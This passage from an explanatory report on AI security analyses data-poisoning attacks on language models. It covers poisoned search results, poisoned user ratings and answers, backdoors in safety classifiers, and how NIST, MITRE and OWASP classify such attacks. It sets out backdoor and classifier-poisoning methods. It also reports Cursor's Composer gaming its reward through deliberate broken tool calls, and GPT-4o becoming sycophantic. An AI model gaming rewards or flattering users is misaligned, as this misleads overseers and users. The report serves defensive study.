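It is uncertain how often this would work in practice. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long moderators would leave such a comment up or how soon a search engine would index it. They also couldn't test commercial agents, which differ widely in their sources. Pages with user-generated content made up 12.1 percent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only three of 748 from OpenAI's Deep Research. People are apparently trying such attacks, though. After an early draft became public, moderators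 of a Reddit forum on medical supplements reported similar ones and changed their rules.

### Why the route determines the remedy

If a claim comes from search, removing the page can correct the answer within days, once the search index updates. DuckDuckGo's summary no longer contained the claim of Trump's death by the time AdNews wrote about it in August.

Removal works less well against a network that copies its stories to many sites. Sadeghi and Blachez point out that Pravda keeps adding new domains and that its sources would remain online even if every Pravda site disappeared. Blocking a site for human readers also doesn't necessarily block it for chatbots. The EU banned the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, but The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that most chatbots still give users access to sanctioned Russian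 state media.

An operator could exclude all user-generated pages from search. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but they doubted that the score captured the value of first-hand experience. Alyukov and colleagues would rather fill data voids with reliable reporting, which gives search tools better sources to find and should also improve later training data.

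None of this changes the weights of an existing model. If the model has learned a false claim, the developer has to train it further or replace it, and anyone who downloaded the old weights will still have the claim. Reliable search results may hide the claim, but it can reappear whenever the model answers without searching. A learned claim is also harder to trace to its source. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* warns that citations disappear once a planted story becomes training data.

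A quick correction in search can also come too late to keep a planted claim out of the next model. If Common Crawl saved the page before its owner deleted it, the archive still has a copy, and developers have to remove that copy from their training data separately.

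## What changes when a deployed language model is retrained on its users' data?

Developers also take training data from their own products. A question that someone types into a chatbot is a test-time input, but if the developer records the conversation and trains the next version on it, the same question becomes training data. The process usually goes like this:

1. The current model answers people's requests.
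2. The company records some of the conversations, along with signs of whether users were satisfied, such as a thumbs-up, an accepted code suggestion or an annoyed reply.
3. It filters this data, for instance to remove personal information.
4. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on what remains.
5. It tests the copy and releases it if the results are good. Users then start producing data for the version after that.

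Someone who can only send inputs to a finished model is limited to exploratory attacks. Once developers use those inputs to retrain the model, anyone with an account can also attempt a causative attack.

### Which products learn from their users

Training on users' data is common among consumer products in 2026. OpenAI further trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describe similar arrangements. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced a similar arrangement for its programming assistant, Copilot, starting on 24 April. The code editor Cursor lets users prevent training with a privacy setting, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

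| Product | Data the company may train on | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Conversations, coding tasks, ratings | Opt out |
| Claude, personal plans | Chats, coding sessions, ratings | Withhold permission |
| Gemini apps | Chats, shared files, feedback | Turn off "Keep Activity" |
| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Inputs, accepted or modified suggestions, surrounding code, ratings | Opt out |
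| Cursor | Prompts, editor actions, code | Turn on "Privacy Mode" |

Rating an answer can override a user's data settings. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Google likewise uses feedback from people who have turned Keep Activity off, together with up to 24 hours of their chats.

OpenAI and GitHub exclude their business customers' data from training by default. But GitHub expects the new data to improve its models "for all users", so a business that contributes no data may still depend on a model trained partly on other users' data.

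These documents describe what the companies allow themselves to do, but not how many conversations end up in training or how much weight a rating carries, so an outsider can't calculate what share of the data an attacker could control.

The companies also don't state in their policies how often they retrain. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over about a year. Cursor updates its Tab model much faster. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

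Cursor trains Tab by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. In a simplified example that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its average reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to show suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time. Suppose honest programmers accept a certain insecure suggestion 10 percent of the time, and a share s of the people who see it are attackers who always accept it. The acceptance rate is then s + 0.1(1 − s), which exceeds 25 percent once s is above one sixth. One sixth of all Cursor users would be an enormous number of people, but a handful might be enough if the suggestion only comes up in code that uses an obscure library. Cursor's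 real reward is more complicated, so this is only an illustration.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor also retrains a larger model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Composer has found ways to game its reward without any attacker. At first the company discarded examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, which spared it a penalty. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The engineers noticed this second behavior through monitoring and changed the reward.

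### Poisoned ratings

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a dishonest evaluator who tries to plant a backdoor through the reward model, which learns from people's ratings to score a chatbot's answers during training. The evaluator writes harmful requests that contain a secret word and always marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The evaluator wants the chatbot to comply with harmful requests that contain the word and refuse those that don't.

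A simulation of this attack used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights and a public set of about 42,500 comparisons. Without poisoning, the smaller reward model preferred the safer answer 73 percent of the time. When the attacker poisoned 212 of the comparisons (0.5 percent), that rate fell to 42.5 percent for requests containing the secret word, while the model judged answers to other requests as well as before.

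The finished chatbots were harder to corrupt, and the backdoor appeared only when the attacker controlled about 5 percent of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. In the last stage of training, the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can no longer influence the scores directly. Three percent was enough if the attacker focused on a single subject or the developer ran this stage twice.

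Rando and Tramèr thought five percent might be impractical for one paid evaluator. They assumed that nobody checked the ratings and that the developer used the same requests in both stages. But they warned that checking could become harder if developers automatically included feedback from millions of untrusted chatbot users. Spammers have already organised to abuse a feedback button, by reporting their own messages to Gmail as "not spam".

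*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker with only an ordinary user's access could do. The attacker chooses the question and the rating, but the model writes the answer. A rating can't reinforce a false claim that the model never makes, so the attacker asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and approves the false one whenever it comes up.

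Researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 rated answers, 10 percent of them from an attacker. One test used the false claim that an animal called a "wag" exists. Given a choice between this claim and a denial, the trained model chose the false claim 65 percent of the time, up from 5 percent. In a test with invented financial news, the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. The model chose the false story 34 percent of the time before the attack and 73 percent of the time after it, even when the training data contained only 100 poisoned ratings alongside 10,000 ordinary ones.

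These figures overstate what a user would see, because the model had to choose between two statements. When simply asked what a wag is, it almost always gave its original answer, even when 40 percent of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. It gave false answers in open-ended tests only when half of 10,000 ratings came from the attacker, and then 16 percent of the time. The attack also had much less effect with DPO, a different method of learning from preferences.

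The attack on programming worked better. The attacker rewarded code that connects to a website without checking its security certificate, and the trained model wrote such code in 60 percent of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a skill a model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, coding assistants may be more exposed than chatbots, since they learn from programmers' choices between suggestions.

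### Poisoned answers

Someone who can write both the question and the answer in a training example has more control over what a model learns than someone who can only rate the answer. GitHub's list of training data includes suggestions that users have modified, and Google's human reviewers propose better responses for training Gemini. Companies also fine-tune models on instructions and answers downloaded from strangers.

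In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) measured how much a few such answers can change a model's behavior. They fine-tuned 12 openly available models, with 2 to 32 billion weights, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the model to mention something the attacker chose, such as a particular country, whenever it wrote a certain kind of text. This required no secret trigger, so anyone who asked for a poem, for instance, might get one that mentioned the chosen country.

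The attack succeeded on the poem task 38.8 percent of the time on average across all models and versions of the attack. For 11 of the 12 models, the best version succeeded more than 70 percent of the time, and the highest rate was 91.5 percent. The chosen word appeared in fewer than 0.5 percent of answers to other tasks on average, and the models' scores on standard tests changed by about one percentage point. Bigger models were not consistently safer, and the design of the poison mattered more than model size. Mentioning the word five times in each example roughly doubled the success rate compared with mentioning it once, while asking for longer texts reduced it.

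Sun and colleagues trained up to six times over on a set of 1,000 examples, which is tiny by the standards of a large chatbot company. Their results are a better guide to the risk for a small firm that adapts an open model to its own business than to the risk for ChatGPT.

### A safeguard that learns from attacks

Many AI companies run a separate model, called a safety classifier, that checks requests and blocks harmful ones. Attackers look for jailbreaks, ways of phrasing a request that get past such protections, so the classifier needs regular updates. In a method called Rapid Response, the company collects new jailbreaks that got through, has a language model write variations on them, and retrains the classifier on the results. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards use this method.

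Retraining data can come from people who never agreed to its use for training. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train its safeguard models, regardless of the user's privacy settings. This is reasonable because few attackers would volunteer their data, but it also lets attackers try to get their messages into the training data by sending ones likely to be flagged.

Huang and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker submits a working jailbreak that also contains hidden instructions for the model that writes the variations. That model then produces examples the attacker chose, and the company trains the classifier to treat them as harmful. The same message is an evasion attack when it arrives, a prompt injection when the company processes it, and a poisoning attack when the company retrains the classifier.

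The group tested this on their own copy of the process by training Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier with 12 billion weights, on 3,000 jailbreak variations and 3,000 harmless requests. Each jailbreak produced about three variations, so 18 planted jailbreaks were enough to poison about 1 percent of the data.

One version of the attack made the classifier block harmless requests. Depending on the poison, it blocked 100 percent of multiple-choice questions, 98 percent of questions about professional law, or 95 percent of requests that mentioned ChatGPT. In the last case, it blocked fewer than 12 percent of requests that mentioned the rival assistants Claude or Gemini. The allergy attack on Autograph similarly made a security system block legitimate traffic.

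Another version of the attack taught the classifier to treat an unrelated topic as a sign of safety. Up to 96 percent of harmful requests got through when the topic was added. The attack worked through what the poisoned examples left out, even though the attacker could only add examples labeled harmful, which one would expect to make the classifier stricter. The backdoor also let through types of jailbreak that the classifier had just trained on.

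The experiment doesn't show that the attack would work on a company's live system. Huang and colleagues used Google's Gemini to write the variations because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused, and a company may have checks that the experiment didn't simulate. Testing the classifier on a fixed set of harmless requests would also quickly show if it blocked every multiple-choice question, but it probably wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because the tester would have to guess the topic.

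### Poison that looks clean

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) wanted to make poisoned training data that filters would miss. They had a language model answer 52,000 everyday requests briefly, under a secret instruction to feel positive about something, such as the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that showed a trace of this attitude, leaving text like "59°" in reply to a question about converting temperatures. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still became much more likely to name the United Kingdom as their favourite country.

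The attack worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini and on open models with 12 and 13 billion parameters. It also survived 11 ways of cleaning the data, including having another model rewrite every answer and having a model given the attack's exact method and target look for suspicious examples. Even a classifier trained on labeled samples of the poison identified the right dataset out of five only about 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Questioning the finished models did sometimes reveal the attack.

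An ordinary chatbot user would struggle to carry out this attack. The main experiments used only poisoned training examples, and in a test with mixed data the effect depended on the poison's share rather than its amount. 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Hillel and colleagues found a different result with false news, so a developer can't assume that a large volume of honest data will always dilute an attack, or that it never will.

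Poisoned data that looks clean can also improve a model's performance. Chaudhari and colleagues altered only the reasoning in a public-style dataset of worked problems, leaving the questions and final answers correct. In one case, changes to the reasoning about organic chemistry led a model to recommend a particular company's product when asked about online privacy. In experiments with models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights, the attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on subjects missing from the training data. Scores on three standard reasoning tests rose by 10 to 15 percent, presumably because most of the reasoning was still sound. A company that chose its training data by test scores could therefore prefer the poisoned set. Reviewing the reasoning with a language model caught some of the poison but also discarded many clean examples.

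Some poisoned data takes effect only when mixed with clean data, as with the backdoors in *Homeopathic Learning*. In one experiment, a model instructed to speak German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second model fine-tuned on them alone continued to answer in English. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction to the fine-tuning data, the second model answered in German 72 percent of the time if the request mentioned Michael, but never for other names.

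| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Model | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in German | Gemma-3-4b | 0% | 98.7% |
| Writes like someone from the 19th century | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mistakes other digits for a 7 | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The numbers in the models' names are their sizes, 8 billion and 4 billion weights. In the misalignment test, clean examples replaced some of the poisoned ones, so the total number of examples stayed the same.

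The proposed explanation is that the learner needs clean examples as well as poisoned ones to separate the trigger's effect from the task's. Suppose the strength of the behaviour is 3a + b, where the task contributes 3a and the trigger contributes b. Every poisoned example contains both and shows the behaviour at full strength, so 3a + b must equal 1. A penalty on complexity favours the smallest weights that fit, which are a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The task then accounts for 0.9 of the behaviour and the trigger for 0.1, so the trigger has little effect in a question about something else. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger and don't show the behaviour, so adding them requires 3a = 0. This makes a = 0 and b = 1, and the trigger alone produces the full behaviour.

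This matters for products that learn from their users, because ordinary users supply many clean examples of the same tasks. A company could train a model on a suspicious batch alone, find nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by mixing the batch with other users' data. The attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and clean data on unrelated tasks did not produce the effect by itself.

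### Time to test and undo

A company that retrains in batches can examine each new model before anyone uses it. The company can hold back recent data until it has checked that data for abuse, compare the new model with older versions, and keep the old weights in case something goes wrong. A model that updates after every input leaves no time for this review, because each change reaches users immediately.

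In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and, among other changes, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. ChatGPT became excessively agreeable, although no attacker was involved. It validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began to restore the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, and few causative attacks on earlier systems were so easy to reverse.

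OpenAI's tests before the release had missed the model's excessive agreeableness. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for agreeableness and decided to go ahead. OpenAI also found that several changes had each seemed beneficial when tested separately but may have caused the problem together. An attacker who can study a company's usual tests might get a harmful change past them at least as easily.

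Rolling back also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT had started to flatter them, but users who don't know a backdoor's secret word see nothing to complain about. Restoring the old weights also leaves the poisoned data in storage, where the next training run may use it again. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a five-year limit for storing chats that users allow the company to train on. Anthropic removes the link between feedback and the user's identity before using the feedback, as Google does with the chats it sends to reviewers. This protects privacy, but it could make it harder to find everything that one attacker contributed.

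Users can't remove poisoned data from a trained model either. If a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic won't use it for future training, but it remains in training runs already under way and in finished models.

Retraining in batches allows time to check the data first, but that time shrinks as batches become more frequent. Cursor tests each new version of Composer for significant regressions before releasing it, but nobody can read billions of tokens in five hours. Waiting longer would make training less effective, because Cursor's method works best on data from the current version of the model. A safety classifier also has to learn quickly to stop a new jailbreak before it spreads.

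Frequent releases could also let an attacker make a series of changes, each too small for a test to detect, as the Boiling Frog attack did with network traffic. Comparing each candidate model with a fixed older version, as well as the latest one, would make this drift easier to see. A company could limit how much any one account contributes to a batch, although that helps less when an attacker can open many free accounts.

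## How do current classifications draw the line, and what are the alternatives?

A user's rating of a chatbot today may become training data next month, so anyone who classifies attacks has to choose whether to sort them by when the attacker acts or by which part of the system changes. Three well-known public schemes, from NIST, MITRE and OWASP, make this choice differently.

### NIST: stages and capabilities

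The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues treats predictive AI, such as a spam filter, separately from generative AI, such as a chatbot. For both, it classifies attacks by whether the attacker acts during the training stage or the deployment stage. An attack that makes a system unusable can begin at either stage, but people usually feel its effects only after deployment.

For predictive AI, a training-time attacker may control some of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the learner's code. This is broader than the Berkeley definition of a causative attack.

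The taxonomy also lists what an attacker needs to control. There are six entries for predictive AI: the training data, the model, the test inputs, the source code, the ability to send queries, and a "label limit". The last is really a restriction, for attackers who can add training examples but can't choose their labels. For generative AI there are four:

- **Training data control:** adding or changing training examples.
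- **Model control:** changing the model's parameters, for instance through a public fine-tuning service.
- **Resource control:** changing documents or web pages that the model will read while in use.
- **Query access:** sending requests to the model.

These capabilities are more informative than the two stages. A jailbreak and a planted retrieval document are both inference-time attacks, but a jailbreak requires only query access, while planting the document requires resource control. The victims also differ, since a third party plants the document and often harms the user. Resource control would presumably also cover a bad example in a file that a company adds to its prompts.

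However, resource control doesn't distinguish between a page that one user wants summarised and a document in a shared index, and it doesn't specify how long the altered text stays in use.

### MITRE and OWASP: retrieval and memory

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue that the US nonprofit MITRE keeps up to date, groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve, such as gathering information or keeping a foothold in a system. Its July 2026 version has separate entries for many of the places an attacker can write to:

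| Technique | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning | Data, labels or feedback used for training or fine-tuning |
| RAG Poisoning | Documents in an index that the system searches |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | An agent's memory or a conversation thread |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Settings, the system prompt, knowledge sources |
| Manipulate AI Model | Weights, architecture, or prompt templates supplied with the model |
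| Evade AI Model | The input |

Retrieval poisoning is therefore separate from both training data poisoning and memory poisoning. The definition in MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* includes both false information and malicious instructions, so it covers the planted statements in *PoisonedRAG*.

ATLAS comes close to classifying attacks by which stored part of the system the attacker writes to, although it does not group them that way. Its entries describe differences in how long these attacks last and what they affect. A malicious message in a thread can influence the agent until the thread ends, and in a shared Slack channel it can affect several people. A changed configuration file outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that uses it. Poisoned training data can affect a model even after the data is gone.

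ATLAS also makes backdoors easier to classify, because it has one entry for poisoning a model and another for adding the trigger to an input. A single attack can be listed under both, so nobody has to choose between training and deployment.

Grouping attacks by purpose puts some training-time and deployment-time attacks in the same category. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS entries, lists RAG poisoning under "Persistence", the heading for techniques attackers use to keep a foothold. ATLAS gives poisoned training data and manipulated models as typical examples of what attackers leave behind to do this.

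OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the ten main risks to language model applications. One entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025), covers tampering with "pre-training, fine-tuning, or embedding data". Retrieval systems have their own entry, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which includes poisoned documents, according to Bugcrowd's *OWASP top 10 security threats facing AI systems*. Since retrieval systems turn documents into embeddings, a planted document could arguably fit either entry.

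SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 list keeps both poisoning, in fifth place, and vector weaknesses, in ninth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* adds that the poisoning entry now includes the subversion of fine-tuning and that the scope of the vector entry is unchanged. None of the ten categories is named after memory. If a web page causes an assistant to save a false note, this could count as prompt injection because of how the note got in, or as a vector weakness if the assistant stores its notes as embeddings. Such overlaps matter less in a ranking of risks than in a taxonomy.

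A separate OWASP guide is closer to the two-way division. *Input threats* groups evasion, prompt injection and attempts to extract data or models, and also calls them "inference-time attacks". *Development-time threats* covers the development environment, but it also advises operators to protect the libraries of plans that agents rely on. It adds a control called "augmentation data integrity" for plans stored at runtime, so stored plans need protection from tampering both during development and at runtime.

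### A third stage, or a different question

Nassiri and colleagues separate context-time attacks, which target the labeled rows in a tabular model's context, from test-time attacks, which target the row it has to classify. Conventional training is a third stage.

Their backdoor attack needs access at two of these stages. They call it a context-time attack because the model learns the link between the trigger and the label from the context. By the same rule, an ordinary backdoor is a training-time attack, which agrees with the Berkeley game.

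They also classify attacks by whether the labels are correct and whether the data is genuine. Both of their attacks take place at the context stage, but these properties distinguish the backdoor, which succeeded, from the selection of genuine rows, which did no harm.

The context stage suits tables because the labeled rows are separate from the row to classify. In a chatbot, the user's question is part of the context too, so "context-time" would need a narrower meaning there.

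In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) classify attacks partly by how long they last. An attack is transient if its effect is limited to a single interaction or session, and persistent if it changes the model's future behaviour. The other four dimensions of their taxonomy are the attacker's entry point, the phase, the attacker's knowledge, and whether the attacker is a user, a third party or part of the supply chain.

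The comparison applies the taxonomy to six kinds of attack. It classifies prompt injection, jailbreaks, data exfiltration and membership inference as transient inference attacks, and data poisoning and backdoors as persistent learning attacks. For these six, the phase predicts the persistence, so the new distinction between transient and persistent attacks adds nothing. It would be more useful for attacks that take place during inference but have lasting effects, such as retrieval and memory poisoning, but the comparison includes neither.

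Villa and colleagues associate persistence with changes to the model's parameters and internal state. This definition leaves the status of attacks on an assistant's memory unclear, because a false note there can affect the assistant's answers for years without changing any parameters.

Their mathematical notation handles combined attacks better. Slightly simplified, it describes an AI system with two procedures:

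model = LEARN(corpus)

result = INFER(prompt, context, model)

The attacker's permissions may include interfering with the data for LEARN, the prompt or context for INFER, or both. An attacker who uses a backdoor has both permissions. But a retrieved document, a stored note and the user's own message all reach the model through INFER, so these permissions don't distinguish between them.

*Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) classifies fifty attacks by target rather than by time, dividing them into attacks on the model and attacks on its infrastructure. It counts both training data and model inputs as parts of the model, so its main division does not separate poisoning from evasion.

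### Six cases

The table compares six attacks described in earlier sections. The second column gives each attack's stage under NIST's scheme, assuming that a third party altered the demonstration.

| Attack | NIST stage | Do weights change? | How long does it last? | Are other users affected? | How can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on bad mail | Training | Yes, the filter's word scores | Until clean mail outweighs it or the operator removes it | Yes, everyone the filter serves | Delete the bad mail and retrain |
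| Altered input | Deployment | No | One input, though the attacker can reuse the trick | Only those who rely on the answer to that input | Nothing to delete, but the model still has the weakness |
| Poisoned web page in pretraining | Training | Yes | Possibly as long as the model is in use | Yes, including users of models built on it | Train further or replace the model |
| Poisoned demonstration | Deployment | No | As long as the prompt is in use | Yes, if they share the prompt | Delete the example |
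| Planted retrieval document | Deployment | No | As long as the document is in the index | Yes, if they ask related questions | Delete the document and any notes based on it |
| Poisoned user feedback | Training | Yes, at the next retraining | Until a clean version replaces the model | Yes, everyone who uses the new version | Restore the old weights and remove the feedback |

NIST's two stages match the column on weights exactly and largely predict the kind of repair. The operator needs different weights in all three training-time cases, but in the deployment-time cases can delete some text or has nothing to delete.

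The stage at which an attack occurs is a poor guide to how long it lasts and whom it affects. A planted document may outlast the language model that reads it, while poisoned data may stop affecting a spam filter within a month if the filter retrains every week on recent mail. The altered input differs from the other five attacks in both respects, because those attacks all change something that the system keeps and uses again for other people's requests.

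Read strictly, Villa and colleagues' definition counts an attack as persistent only if it changes the model, so the demonstration and the document would be transient. If persistence only means that the effect outlasts a session, both are persistent, and the altered input is the only transient attack in the table. The second reading is more useful because it separates attacks that the NIST stages group together. A context stage would separate the demonstration from the altered input, and could also include the document, but it wouldn't show how long an operator keeps a prompt, which can range from a single request to years.

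### Is the two-way division worth keeping?

One argument for keeping the divide between training-time and test-time attacks is that it often shows who is responsible. Vassilev and colleagues point out that in generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. A company that rents a language model can check its own demonstrations and documents, but it can't inspect the web pages its supplier trained on. The supplier can screen those pages but can't control what a customer puts in an index.

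Researchers also need different methods for the two kinds of attack. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, built a taxonomy of inference-time attacks from 932 papers and left out training attacks because they "require a fundamentally different threat model". They define an inference-time attack as one that goes through the model's input interface and needs no access to the weights or the training process, so researchers can test it without training a model.

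More categories would also mean more names, and the field already uses names inconsistently. Iyer and colleagues found 29 names for a single attack, GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Most people in the field already understand "training-time" and "inference-time", and a finer scheme would help little if people used its terms differently.

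The argument from responsibility is weaker when one company trains the model, runs the search index, stores the memories and collects the ratings, as the developer of a consumer chatbot may do. Poisoned user feedback crosses the line between training time and test time even when different companies do these jobs.

Some defences also apply to both training-time and test-time attacks. Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing applications on the assumption that the model may produce malicious output, which limits the harm from a poisoned model as well as from a poisoned document. Checking where a text came from is useful both before training on it and before adding it to an index.

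The division can also leave some attacks without an obvious place. Iyer and colleagues sort attacks by their target and by the layer of defence they bypass. They list 49 types of indirect injection, in which the attack arrives through outside content. Of these, 45 aim to take control of the system or its tools, and four aim to disrupt the service. A planted document that only makes a chatbot repeat a falsehood does not take control, disrupt the service or poison the training data.

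Whether an attack changes the weights also does not reliably indicate when the attacker acts or whether other users are harmed. Someone who downloads an open model and fine-tunes it to stop refusing harmful requests changes the weights, but only in a private copy. In July 2026, ATLAS added an entry for an attack that can harm other users without changing the weights. Some model files include a template that assembles the text sent to the model. An attacker who edits the template before the victim downloads the file can add hidden instructions to every later request. Retraining would not fix this, but replacing the template would.

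The division into training-time and test-time attacks is most useful for deciding whether a model's weights need repair, provided someone has checked whether they changed. It is less useful for investigating an incident. If investigators report a planted document as an "inference-time attack", the operator may clear the affected conversation and leave the document in the index. If they name the index in the report, the operator can see what to delete and which users' answers to check.
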